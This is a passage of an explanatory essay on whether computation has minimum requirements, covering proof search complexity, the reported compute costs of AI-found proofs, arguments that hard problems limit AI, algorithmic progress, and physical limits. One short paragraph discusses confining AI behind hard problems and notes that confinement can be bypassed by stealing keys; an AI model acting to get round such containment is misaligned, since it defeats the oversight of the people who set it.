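But Wolfram offered no way to tell in advance which aspects those would be. If AIFS had failed to predict rain, he could have attributed the failure to irreducibility, and since it succeeded, he can say that it found a pocket of reducibility. His treatment of the three-body problem follows the same pattern. Because his idea fits either result, it doesn't help much in deciding whether to spend money on training a network.

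The physical models are also shortcuts. The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, and the IFS replaces them with averages over boxes 9 km wide. Molecular dynamics replaces quantum mechanics with a simpler model of the forces between atoms. Neither simulates the real process step by step, so even if that process is irreducible, its irreducibility doesn't determine how much compute a useful forecast needs. The networks simplify further, using coarser descriptions and longer steps that they learned from data.

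Irreducibility is a better guide to the compute required when people need an exact answer and every detail affects it. Wolfram tried to train a network on the centre column of Rule 30 and failed, and that question has no obvious approximate version. Irreducibility has been a poor guide for natural systems, where approximate answers are usually enough. On ECMWF's figures, a learned model can match the quality of an IFS forecast with about a thousandth of the energy.

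## How much computation it takes to find a proof

An almost correct proof does not establish its theorem, so a finished proof cannot rely on the kind of approximations that let learned weather models forecast with little computation. People easily confuse the computation needed to check a proof, to write it out and to find it. Checking a proof takes little more time than reading it carefully. Writing it out takes at least as many steps as it has symbols. Finding it can take vastly more computation than either, but mathematicians have proved very little about how much more.

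### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could find proofs. Gödel imagined a machine that takes a formula of first-order logic, the standard language for formal proofs, together with a number n, and decides whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine takes on the hardest formula. A machine can always try every string of n symbols, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Gödel asked how slowly φ(n) could grow for the best possible machine.

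Gödel wrote that if the number of steps needed to find a proof of n symbols grew like n or n², a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. They could choose n so large that nobody would care about longer proofs. For a proof of a million symbols, n² is 10¹² steps, which a laptop can do in minutes. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible, since the only minimum he could see was proportional to n.

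Gödel was essentially asking the P versus NP question, 15 years before Cook and Levin. Sam Buss proved in 1995 that Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so a machine can solve it in polynomial time if and only if P = NP. Buss also proved the lower bound that Gödel had mentioned, which is hardly more than the time it takes to write the proof down.

Without the limit on length, the problem is undecidable, as Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936. This implies that some short theorems have extremely long proofs. If every provable statement of m symbols had a proof of at most 2^(2^m) symbols, a machine could determine whether any given statement is provable by trying all strings up to that length, which would contradict undecidability. The same argument rules out every other limit that a machine could calculate.

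### Theorems that need long proofs

The length of a theorem's shortest proof depends on the axioms. Gödel's *speed-up theorem* of 1936 compares a system with a stronger one. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length L in the stronger system but none shorter than f(L) in the weaker one.

A later example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Consider the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If such a proof existed, the statement would be false, and we could prove that in Peano arithmetic by checking the proof, so the axioms would be inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, the statement is therefore true. It has a proof in Peano arithmetic that checks every shorter string, but that proof is too long for anyone to write out. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is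 consistent turns the argument in this paragraph into a proof of a few pages.

More natural examples exist for *resolution*, a restricted type of proof that works on clauses like those in 3-SAT. From "A or x" and "B or not x" it derives "A or B". A resolution proof that a formula has no solution derives clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. One example uses the pigeonhole principle, which holds that n pigeons don't fit into n − 1 holes without sharing. Its negation can be written as a formula with a variable for each placement of a pigeon in a hole. The formula has, for each pigeon, a clause requiring it to have a hole, and further clauses forbidding any two pigeons to share one.

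Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many clauses to refute this formula. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi simplified the proof in 1996 and obtained a minimum of 2^(n/20) clauses for large n. With 2,000 pigeons, the formula has about 4 billion clauses, and a resolution proof needs at least 10³⁰. Their argument considers only arrangements that put one pigeon in every hole and leave one pigeon out:

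1. In these arrangements, "pigeon 3 is not in hole 5" means that some other pigeon is in hole 5. Every clause can therefore be rewritten as a list of placements joined by "or".
2. For each clause, count the fewest pigeons that must have holes for the clause to follow. The starting clauses need at most one, the empty clause needs all n, and a derived clause needs at most as many as its two premises together. So for some clause in the proof, the number k lies between n/3 and 2n/3.
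3. That clause is long. For each of its k pigeons, there is an arrangement that leaves the pigeon out and makes the clause false. Give it the hole of any pigeon outside the group. All k pigeons now have holes, so the clause becomes true, and only the new placement can have made it true. The clause must therefore contain that placement. There are k(n − k) of these placements, or at least 2n²/9.
4. Call a clause long if it lists at least n²/10 placements. There are fewer than n² placements in total, so one of them appears in at least a tenth of the long clauses. Making that placement permanent satisfies all those clauses and leaves the same problem with one pigeon and one hole fewer. If the proof had fewer than 2^(n/20) long clauses, about n/3 rounds would remove them all. But the remaining two thirds of the pigeons still require a long clause by step 3, which is a contradiction.

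A person can prove the principle in one line by counting. In 1976 Stephen Cook showed that resolution can prove it in polynomially many steps if allowed to introduce abbreviations for combinations of variables. Haken's bound therefore doesn't apply to Lean, which allows definitions. It does apply to the basic version of clause learning, the technique used in practical 3-SAT solvers, because a run that finds no solution amounts to a resolution proof.

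Nobody has proved that some family of true formulas needs proofs of more than polynomial length in every proof system. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that such a result would imply P ≠ NP.

### A search method that is optimal but useless

Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side. It finds proofs as fast as any other method up to a constant factor, but that factor is too large for the guarantee to have practical value. In the usual version, every extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, gets one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the search takes about 10³⁰¹ times as long as that program would take alone. A language model with 10¹² parameters, stored in one byte each, is a much longer program, with at least 8 × 10¹² bits.

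In 2002 Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to about 5 for programs with a provable limit on their running time. But his method finds those limits by searching through all possible proofs, which adds a one-off computation that grows exponentially with the length of the proof needed.

Useful provers differ from Levin's search mainly in what they try first. A trained model tries promising ideas early because it has learned from existing mathematics, and training uses much of the compute needed to do this.

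### Tokens, hours and dollars

Anthropic reports an unusually precise figure for its 3-SAT algorithm: the model produced 14 million tokens in finding the core of the algorithm. This excludes the later work on the presentation, which researchers did with Claude. The total is only a third more than a model would need to write out all the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks.

At two FLOPs per active parameter for each token, a model with 10¹¹ to 10¹² active parameters would use about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to write 14 million tokens. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do that in 47 minutes to 8 hours at full speed. The estimate leaves out input processing, any failed runs, training, and attention. If a model with 10¹¹ parameters and 80 layers had kept all 14 million tokens in a single context, ordinary attention would have added about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a hundred times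 the estimate for a model of that size.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI published results on 372 of them in its October release. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which they guess very roughly to be 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function, one of the most important results in the release, didn't come from the standard procedure, and they assume it took much more compute.

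Even the published cost of an earlier set of ten results, from the summer of 2026, is ambiguous. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as putting "the total number of tokens" for the solutions at roughly $2,000, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood the figure as a limit for each problem. The cost per problem was therefore between $200 and $2,000, at the public prices of another model.

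Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, was much more expensive. The company's July 2026 report *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* gives 60 hours and about $100,000 for an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A researcher worked with the model, and Willison quotes a reminder from one prompt that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

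Other reports give only a duration or a number of agents. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that Physical Superintelligence's system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The company used its own software around an internal Claude model, and Aaronson doesn't know how much each contributed to the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to show that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. If each agent wrote a million tokens, they wrote 10 billion in total, about 700 times as many as the 3-SAT search used.

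### Nine pages on Landau–Siegel zeros

The October release also contained a short proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These zeros concern patterns that label each prime number 1 or −1, apart from a few labelled 0. One such pattern labels primes 1 if they are one more than a multiple of 4 and −1 if they are one less. In the long run, the two labels occur equally often. Each pattern has a function called an *L-function*, and a Landau–Siegel zero is a number just below 1 where this function equals zero. If a pattern had such a zero, it would label almost all primes −1 over a very long initial range.

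OpenAI's proof shows that such a bias is impossible. *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026) explains the proof as two estimates of one whole number. The number comes from the determinant of a large table, which is built so that the determinant can't be zero. The table's entries are fairly small, so the number's logarithm is at most about 13/16 of a certain quantity. But every prime labelled −1 divides the number many times. If nearly all primes had that label, these factors alone would make the logarithm at least about as large as that quantity. The two estimates contradict each other, so the zero can't exist.

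Banks notes that determinant arguments of this kind were familiar from another part of number theory, and that the proof uses only one fact about the L-function, a classical inequality. Mathematicians had therefore known both the arguments and the inequality for decades.

Mathematicians shortened the proof within weeks. The original manuscript has eight or nine pages, depending on the count. *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) replaces the original's determinant with the pigeonhole principle and a 1981 theorem of David Masser. Ben Green's version takes five pages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Guo, 2026) is longer but uses only elementary arithmetic and calculus, and it calculates how far from 1 any zero must be.

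A 199-page paper on the zeta function in the same release had already excluded these zeros, which lie just below 1, by proving that no L-function of this type has a zero with real part above 7/8. Anyone who judged the difficulty of the Landau–Siegel problem by that paper would have overestimated the length of proof it needs by a factor of about 40.

A proof's page count also depends on what it may cite. Kerr's proof is short partly because it relies on Masser's theorem, and a version that started from the axioms would be much longer.

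### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x. For x = 10²⁰, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ primes, and the estimate would be off by at most about 10¹⁰. OpenAI's result about the 7/8 line limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), or about 3 × 10¹⁷.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to L-functions like those above, found with an internal Claude model. The proof consisted only of Lean code, 17.4 million lines according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to need some time to extract the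 strategy, which seemed to use the full power of several modern theories.

Checking went much faster. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by the next day he had compiled all 175,187 files on university servers, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and run a second, independently written checker without finding an error. Independent checkers are useful because Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Aaronson wrote that several AI results had needed to be retracted so far, but none that had a Lean proof.

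On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one. After five days, the readable edition was 58 times shorter than the original. Six checkers accepted the compact edition in a five-hour run. Even if that run kept 100 processor cores busy at 3 billion instructions a second each, it would have used only about 5 × 10¹⁵ instructions.

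At ten tokens per line, a language model would use more computation than that just to write the proof out:

| Task | Tokens | FLOPs with 10¹¹ to 10¹² active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the original Riemann proof once | 174 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Write out the readable edition once | 3 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Find the 3-SAT algorithm | 14 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁹ |
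| Attempt one problem from the October release | 1 to 20 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁹ |

So writing out the first Riemann proof once would take about twelve times as many tokens as the whole search for the 3-SAT algorithm. A long formal proof can be mostly routine steps, so its length is a poor guide to how hard it was to find.

People also want to understand a proof, which takes additional work. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

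### Why none of these figures is a minimum

Every figure above is an upper bound, because a better model, or the same model with a better prompt, might have found the same proof with a hundredth of the tokens. The minimum for a single theorem can't be large anyway, since some program simply prints the shortest proof. Now that Kerr's paper exists, for example, a program can print it in a few thousand tokens without repeating the search.

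A short proof doesn't necessarily take little computation to find. If the Landau–Siegel proof took the release's average of three hours, the search was short for that model in October 2026, but people had looked for the same proof for several decades without finding it.

The published figures also come from a selected sample. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes its ten results as "a selection", and Willison pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other problems it had spent the same money on without solving them. The October release does give the number of attempts. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, OpenAI spent 12,000 hours on 372 results, or about 32 hours per result. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers only 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, which raises the figure to about 51 hours per full solution.

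Even from that average, we can infer little about the problems that remain open. The model failed to solve about 3,600 problems, but this means only that it didn't find proofs within its budget. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was missing from the October release, and Aaronson assumes that OpenAI had tried it. About a month later, another company announced a proof. According to 凤凰网, Aaronson also noted that the release left out P = BPP, a smaller problem, related to P versus NP, about whether algorithms need randomness. He doubted that it was missing because OpenAI hadn't tried it.

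Training is the largest omission. If training the model that found the 3-SAT algorithm took 10²⁵ FLOPs, it used at least 300,000 times as much compute as the search. The model has many other uses, so only part of its training should count toward any one theorem, but leaving training out altogether understates the compute that proofs require. The model also learned from centuries of published mathematics, and nobody has counted the work that went into producing it.

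### Short proofs and P versus NP

Lichtman suggested that the Landau–Siegel proof hints at P ≠ NP. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that "obvious" is always relative and that many open problems had turned out to be obvious to AI. The number theorist Abhishek Saha asked how mathematicians could have missed a five-page proof for so long.

Batson's reply seems right, because the best possible program might find the proof in very few steps. But AI finding proofs with little compute doesn't suggest that P = NP either, because Gödel's φ(n) measures the hardest formulas of each size, and the theorems mathematicians care about may be much easier.

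Cryptography provides better examples of short proofs that are hard to find. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product. Either prime is a 300-digit proof that the product has a 300-digit factor, and a computer can check it in an instant. No published method can find either prime on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, even though people have strong financial reasons to look for one. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method would exist. The evidence that factoring is hard still comes only from failed searches for a fast method, but the problem can be posed at any size, and hard cases are easy to produce.

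In Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalled that in 2022 he had predicted a world with most of the benefits of P = NP but with cryptography intact. He hadn't expected AI to find proofs of new theorems within five years. He now asks what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. One answer is that a fast version of the machine in Gödel's letter could also establish that a statement has no proof of a million symbols or fewer. A language model that stops after three hours without finding a proof leaves that question open.

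## Whether AI as a whole has a minimum compute requirement

A minimum compute requirement can be defined only for a precisely stated problem, such as finding a proof of n symbols, and nobody has stated "be a capable AI" that precisely. Some writers still argue that hard problems limit AI in general. They reason that planning, design and research are full of such problems, so a machine that did this work far better than people would need an impossible amount of compute. Others think complexity theory has almost no bearing on what AI can do.

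### The argument from hard problems

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes two people who make this argument. One is Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who wrote that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them "need never fear for lack of work". He thought the same was true of intelligence, which he described as a huge collection of tasks that vary widely in difficulty.

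*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* lists everyday problems such as arranging a meeting, seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase and planning errands. The general version of each is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method always finds the best answer. On this view, a language model that thinks for longer will keep improving its answers but can't keep up with exponential growth. But errands are a poor example, because Bellman's method finds the shortest route through 15 stops in about 7 million steps, even though there are more than a trillion possible orders.

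Gwern also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who applied the idea to AI systems that design their successors. Suppose a team with capability 1 can build an AI with capability 2 in a year, and the work required grows with the square of the capability. The AI does twice as much work in a year as the team did, which is enough to build a successor with capability 2.83. The next two reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence never passes 4. If the work instead grows as e^x, where x is the capability, the limit is about 3.15.

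Naam had earlier put the point more strongly, writing that under the square rule an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. That doesn't follow, since the makers had already built the first AI with half its intelligence. Gwern also points out that the AI could copy itself.

Naam's limit depends on every generation having the same amount of compute. If compute doubles with each generation, the square rule gives capabilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, with no limit. Under the exponential rule, capability still grows without limit, but slowly. Nobody has established which rule applies or what a unit of capability would be.

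### Why the argument is weak

Myhrvold named chess and Go as games AI had already mastered, but both are hard in the same sense as the problems he expected to stay out of reach. Finding the winner from an arbitrary position in n-by-n chess provably takes exponential time. Chess programs still beat every human player because they only have to choose better moves than their opponents, not perfect ones. Aaronson has made the same point about P versus NP, that machines could surpass people with better imperfect methods, without solving every NP problem quickly.

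Many large instances of NP-hard problems are also easy in practice. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a satisfiability formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds. Other programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

Accepting approximate answers doesn't always make a problem easier. If every clause of a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, random values satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas that have a solution, though this result is again about the worst formulas.

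Even if extra compute brings only a small improvement, that improvement can matter a lot. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. Ignoring draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern makes a similar point about shipping companies. Their profits are only a few per cent of revenue, so a company that removed the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes would gain a large advantage.

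*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 post, goes further and calls complexity results "mostly irrelevant" to the limits of AI. That seems too strong, because these results matter when a task needs an exact answer or when an opponent chooses the instance. Cryptography involves both, and the post predicts that some ciphers will withstand even a superintelligence. It adds that this may not matter much if the superintelligence can achieve its goals without breaking those ciphers.

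*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, makes a more optimistic version of the argument. It proposes confining AI with problems that no machine can solve efficiently, as cryptographers confine attackers. But an attacker who can't break a cipher can still steal the key, and Gwern lists many ways the US National Security Agency has got around encryption without breaking it. "Intelligence" has no mathematical definition, as the essay correctly points out, so no theorem about hard problems gives a minimum compute for it.

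Gwern objected to the post on NP-hard problems, and its writer mostly accepted the objections in the comments, concluding that complexity is a "soft limit in some circumstances". One reader had pointed out that a language model doesn't need to solve a packing problem in words, because it can recognise the problem and run a specialised solver.

### How quickly algorithms improve

Even if theory gives no minimum for AI, measurements might show whether its compute requirements are approaching one. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of the methods for solving one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while about 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For inputs of a million items, 30% of families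 had gained more from better algorithms than from faster hardware, and for a billion items 43% had.

An algorithm family that has stopped improving hasn't necessarily reached a minimum. Comparison sorting stopped improving because merge sort, invented in 1945, was already close to the proven minimum. The best known methods for 3SUM also stayed near n² steps for decades, but a faster method existed that nobody had found.

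AI systems have no single input size, so researchers ask how much training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this amount falls about sixfold each year. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, which let them place models that had never taken the same test on one scale. A statistical analysis then separated the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a capability index based on this method, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

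A made-up example shows how this produces a rate. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 0.4 units with the same algorithms, and a year of better algorithms adds 0.3 units with the same compute. Getting those 0.3 units from compute alone would take 10^(0.3/0.4), or about 5.6, times as much, so the new algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 5.6. If ten times as much compute adds 0.6 units instead, the factor is only about 3.2. Developers increased compute and improved algorithms during the same years, so it is hard to tell which factor is right.

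The rate also depends on the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOPs but by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A real example is the transformer, which replaced an older type of network around 2017. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that its advantage grows with scale. A rate measured on large models may therefore overstate the reduction in compute for small ones.

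Training compute also leaves out the cost of running a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected past and current prices for running benchmarks, because much of the progress on difficult ones had come from models that cost more to run.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These included models that set new performance records. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 116 days to do 10²⁶ operations.

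backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining, and that many of the models used "considerably less". A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company now wants regulation to start at 10²⁵ FLOPs, because a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models.

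For models as capable as those, 10²⁶ FLOPs is therefore an upper bound on the minimum training compute. This figure excludes the compute used for the experiments that led to the efficient methods. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

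Researchers disagree about how much those experiments contribute. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

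Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have increased its research compute to make use of AI's help. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. If this is right, finding ways to train with less compute itself takes a lot of compute.

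### OpenAI's loss curve

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Its *loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that much of modern AI consists of using what models learn from prediction.

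The record covers 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. In the METR report *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

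The graph plots loss against date, not compute, so a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that the compute required is falling seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the change, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions other concerns, including the small amount of test data and a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

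Models can also improve a lot with little change in loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss misses *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the capability of the best such models.

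### Why a trend doesn't reveal where it will stop

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability starts at 10²⁶ FLOPs and falls sixfold every year. After ten years it would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which one fast chip could do in half an hour. After 34 years it would be less than one operation. The trend must therefore end before then, but we can't tell from the data whether it will end next year or after the requirement has fallen by another factor of a million.

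Matrix multiplication shows that slow progress on a problem doesn't establish its minimum compute. The best known exponent barely moved between 1990 and August 2026, which might have suggested a floor near 2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent for arithmetic circuits is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

Researchers do sometimes fit a curve that levels off. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the loss of transformers with N parameters trained on D tokens:

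loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

However large N and D become, the predicted loss stays above 1.69. Some limit of this kind must exist, because text is partly unpredictable. But the formula describes one type of model trained in one way, so it can't establish how much compute a different design would need.

### What a model has to store

A more direct approach starts from what any capable system must contain. If it has to reproduce a billion unrelated facts of 20 bits each, it needs at least 2 × 10¹⁰ bits of memory, or 2.5 gigabytes. With fewer bits, two different collections of facts would produce the same memory contents, and the system would get at least one of them wrong.

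*Physics of Language Models* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, storing the billion facts would take 10 billion parameters. A model that used every parameter for each token would need about 20 billion FLOPs per token.

The proven part of this is a minimum for memory, not computation. A program can look up one fact in a table without reading the others, and an AI with a search engine doesn't have to store the facts. Writing 2 × 10¹⁰ bits into memory once takes at least about that many bit operations, a minimum far below 10²⁶.

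### How many examples learning takes

*Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and a coin toss decided whether the right answer to each is "yes" or "no". The learner sees random inputs with their answers and can only guess the rest. After m examples, a fraction of about e^(−m/1,000,000) of the inputs remains unseen, and the learner guesses wrong on half of those. Bringing the error down to 1% takes about 3.9 million examples. Since reading each example takes at least one step, the learner also needs at least that many steps of compute.

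Most things worth learning have more structure than coin tosses. The general theory measures the variety of possible rules by their *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989 that reducing the error to ε can take a number of examples proportional to d/ε. This result can't be applied to AI because nobody knows which rules the world might follow.

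The minimum can also depend on how the learner uses its examples. Suppose someone secretly picks some of 100 positions, and each example gives 100 random bits and whether the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s. Each example is a linear equation, so a learner can almost always find the positions by solving slightly more than 100 of them, which takes about a million bit operations. But Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that a learner that uses only approximate averages over many examples needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the number of positions.

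People learn language from far fewer words than current models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children also see and touch things, and they start with brains that evolution has shaped.

### Brains and evolution

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second would probably be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. One of his methods starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If imitating a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs a second, near the bottom of this range.

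If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, a hundredth of Kaplan's figure. 10²⁴ FLOPs can then be enough for a learner that starts out like a newborn, but this isn't a minimum, because a better design might need much less.

Evolution's search for that starting point took far more computation. In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ FLOPs. *10 quick takes about AGI* treats evolution as an upper bound on how hard it is to discover algorithms for reasoning. A commenter objected that evolution had an "unimaginably vast" amount of physical computation to work with, which is a good reason to think the bound is very loose.

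The same post suggests estimating AI's compute needs from the share of the brain whose work machines can already do. If that share were 20%, human-level AI would need about five times the compute of the systems of the time. The result depends heavily on the share. If machines could do only the work of the visual cortex, which the post says has 280 million of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons, the factor would be nearly 300. The method also assumes that current systems and brains divide their resources between tasks in similar proportions, which nobody has shown.

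### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum on energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

If each FLOP erases 16 bits, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would need at least about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 1,000 watts would use 28 million kilowatt-hours for the same run. Current hardware could become about 20 million times more efficient before it reached this limit.

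Even that isn't a strict minimum for the calculation, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing, if it has enough extra memory and time.

In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) tries to use Landauer's limit to derive a lower bound on the power that intelligence requires. He defines intelligence as a weighted total of scores on a set of tasks, and assumes that this total is at most a constant α times the number of irreversible operations. This implies a minimum power per unit of intelligence. But Perrier doesn't derive a value for α, and he acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the approach applies. A better algorithm could get the same scores with fewer irreversible operations, which would raise α and lower the minimum. Landauer's limit gives the minimum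 energy needed to erase a bit, but it doesn't determine how many bits an intelligent machine has to erase.
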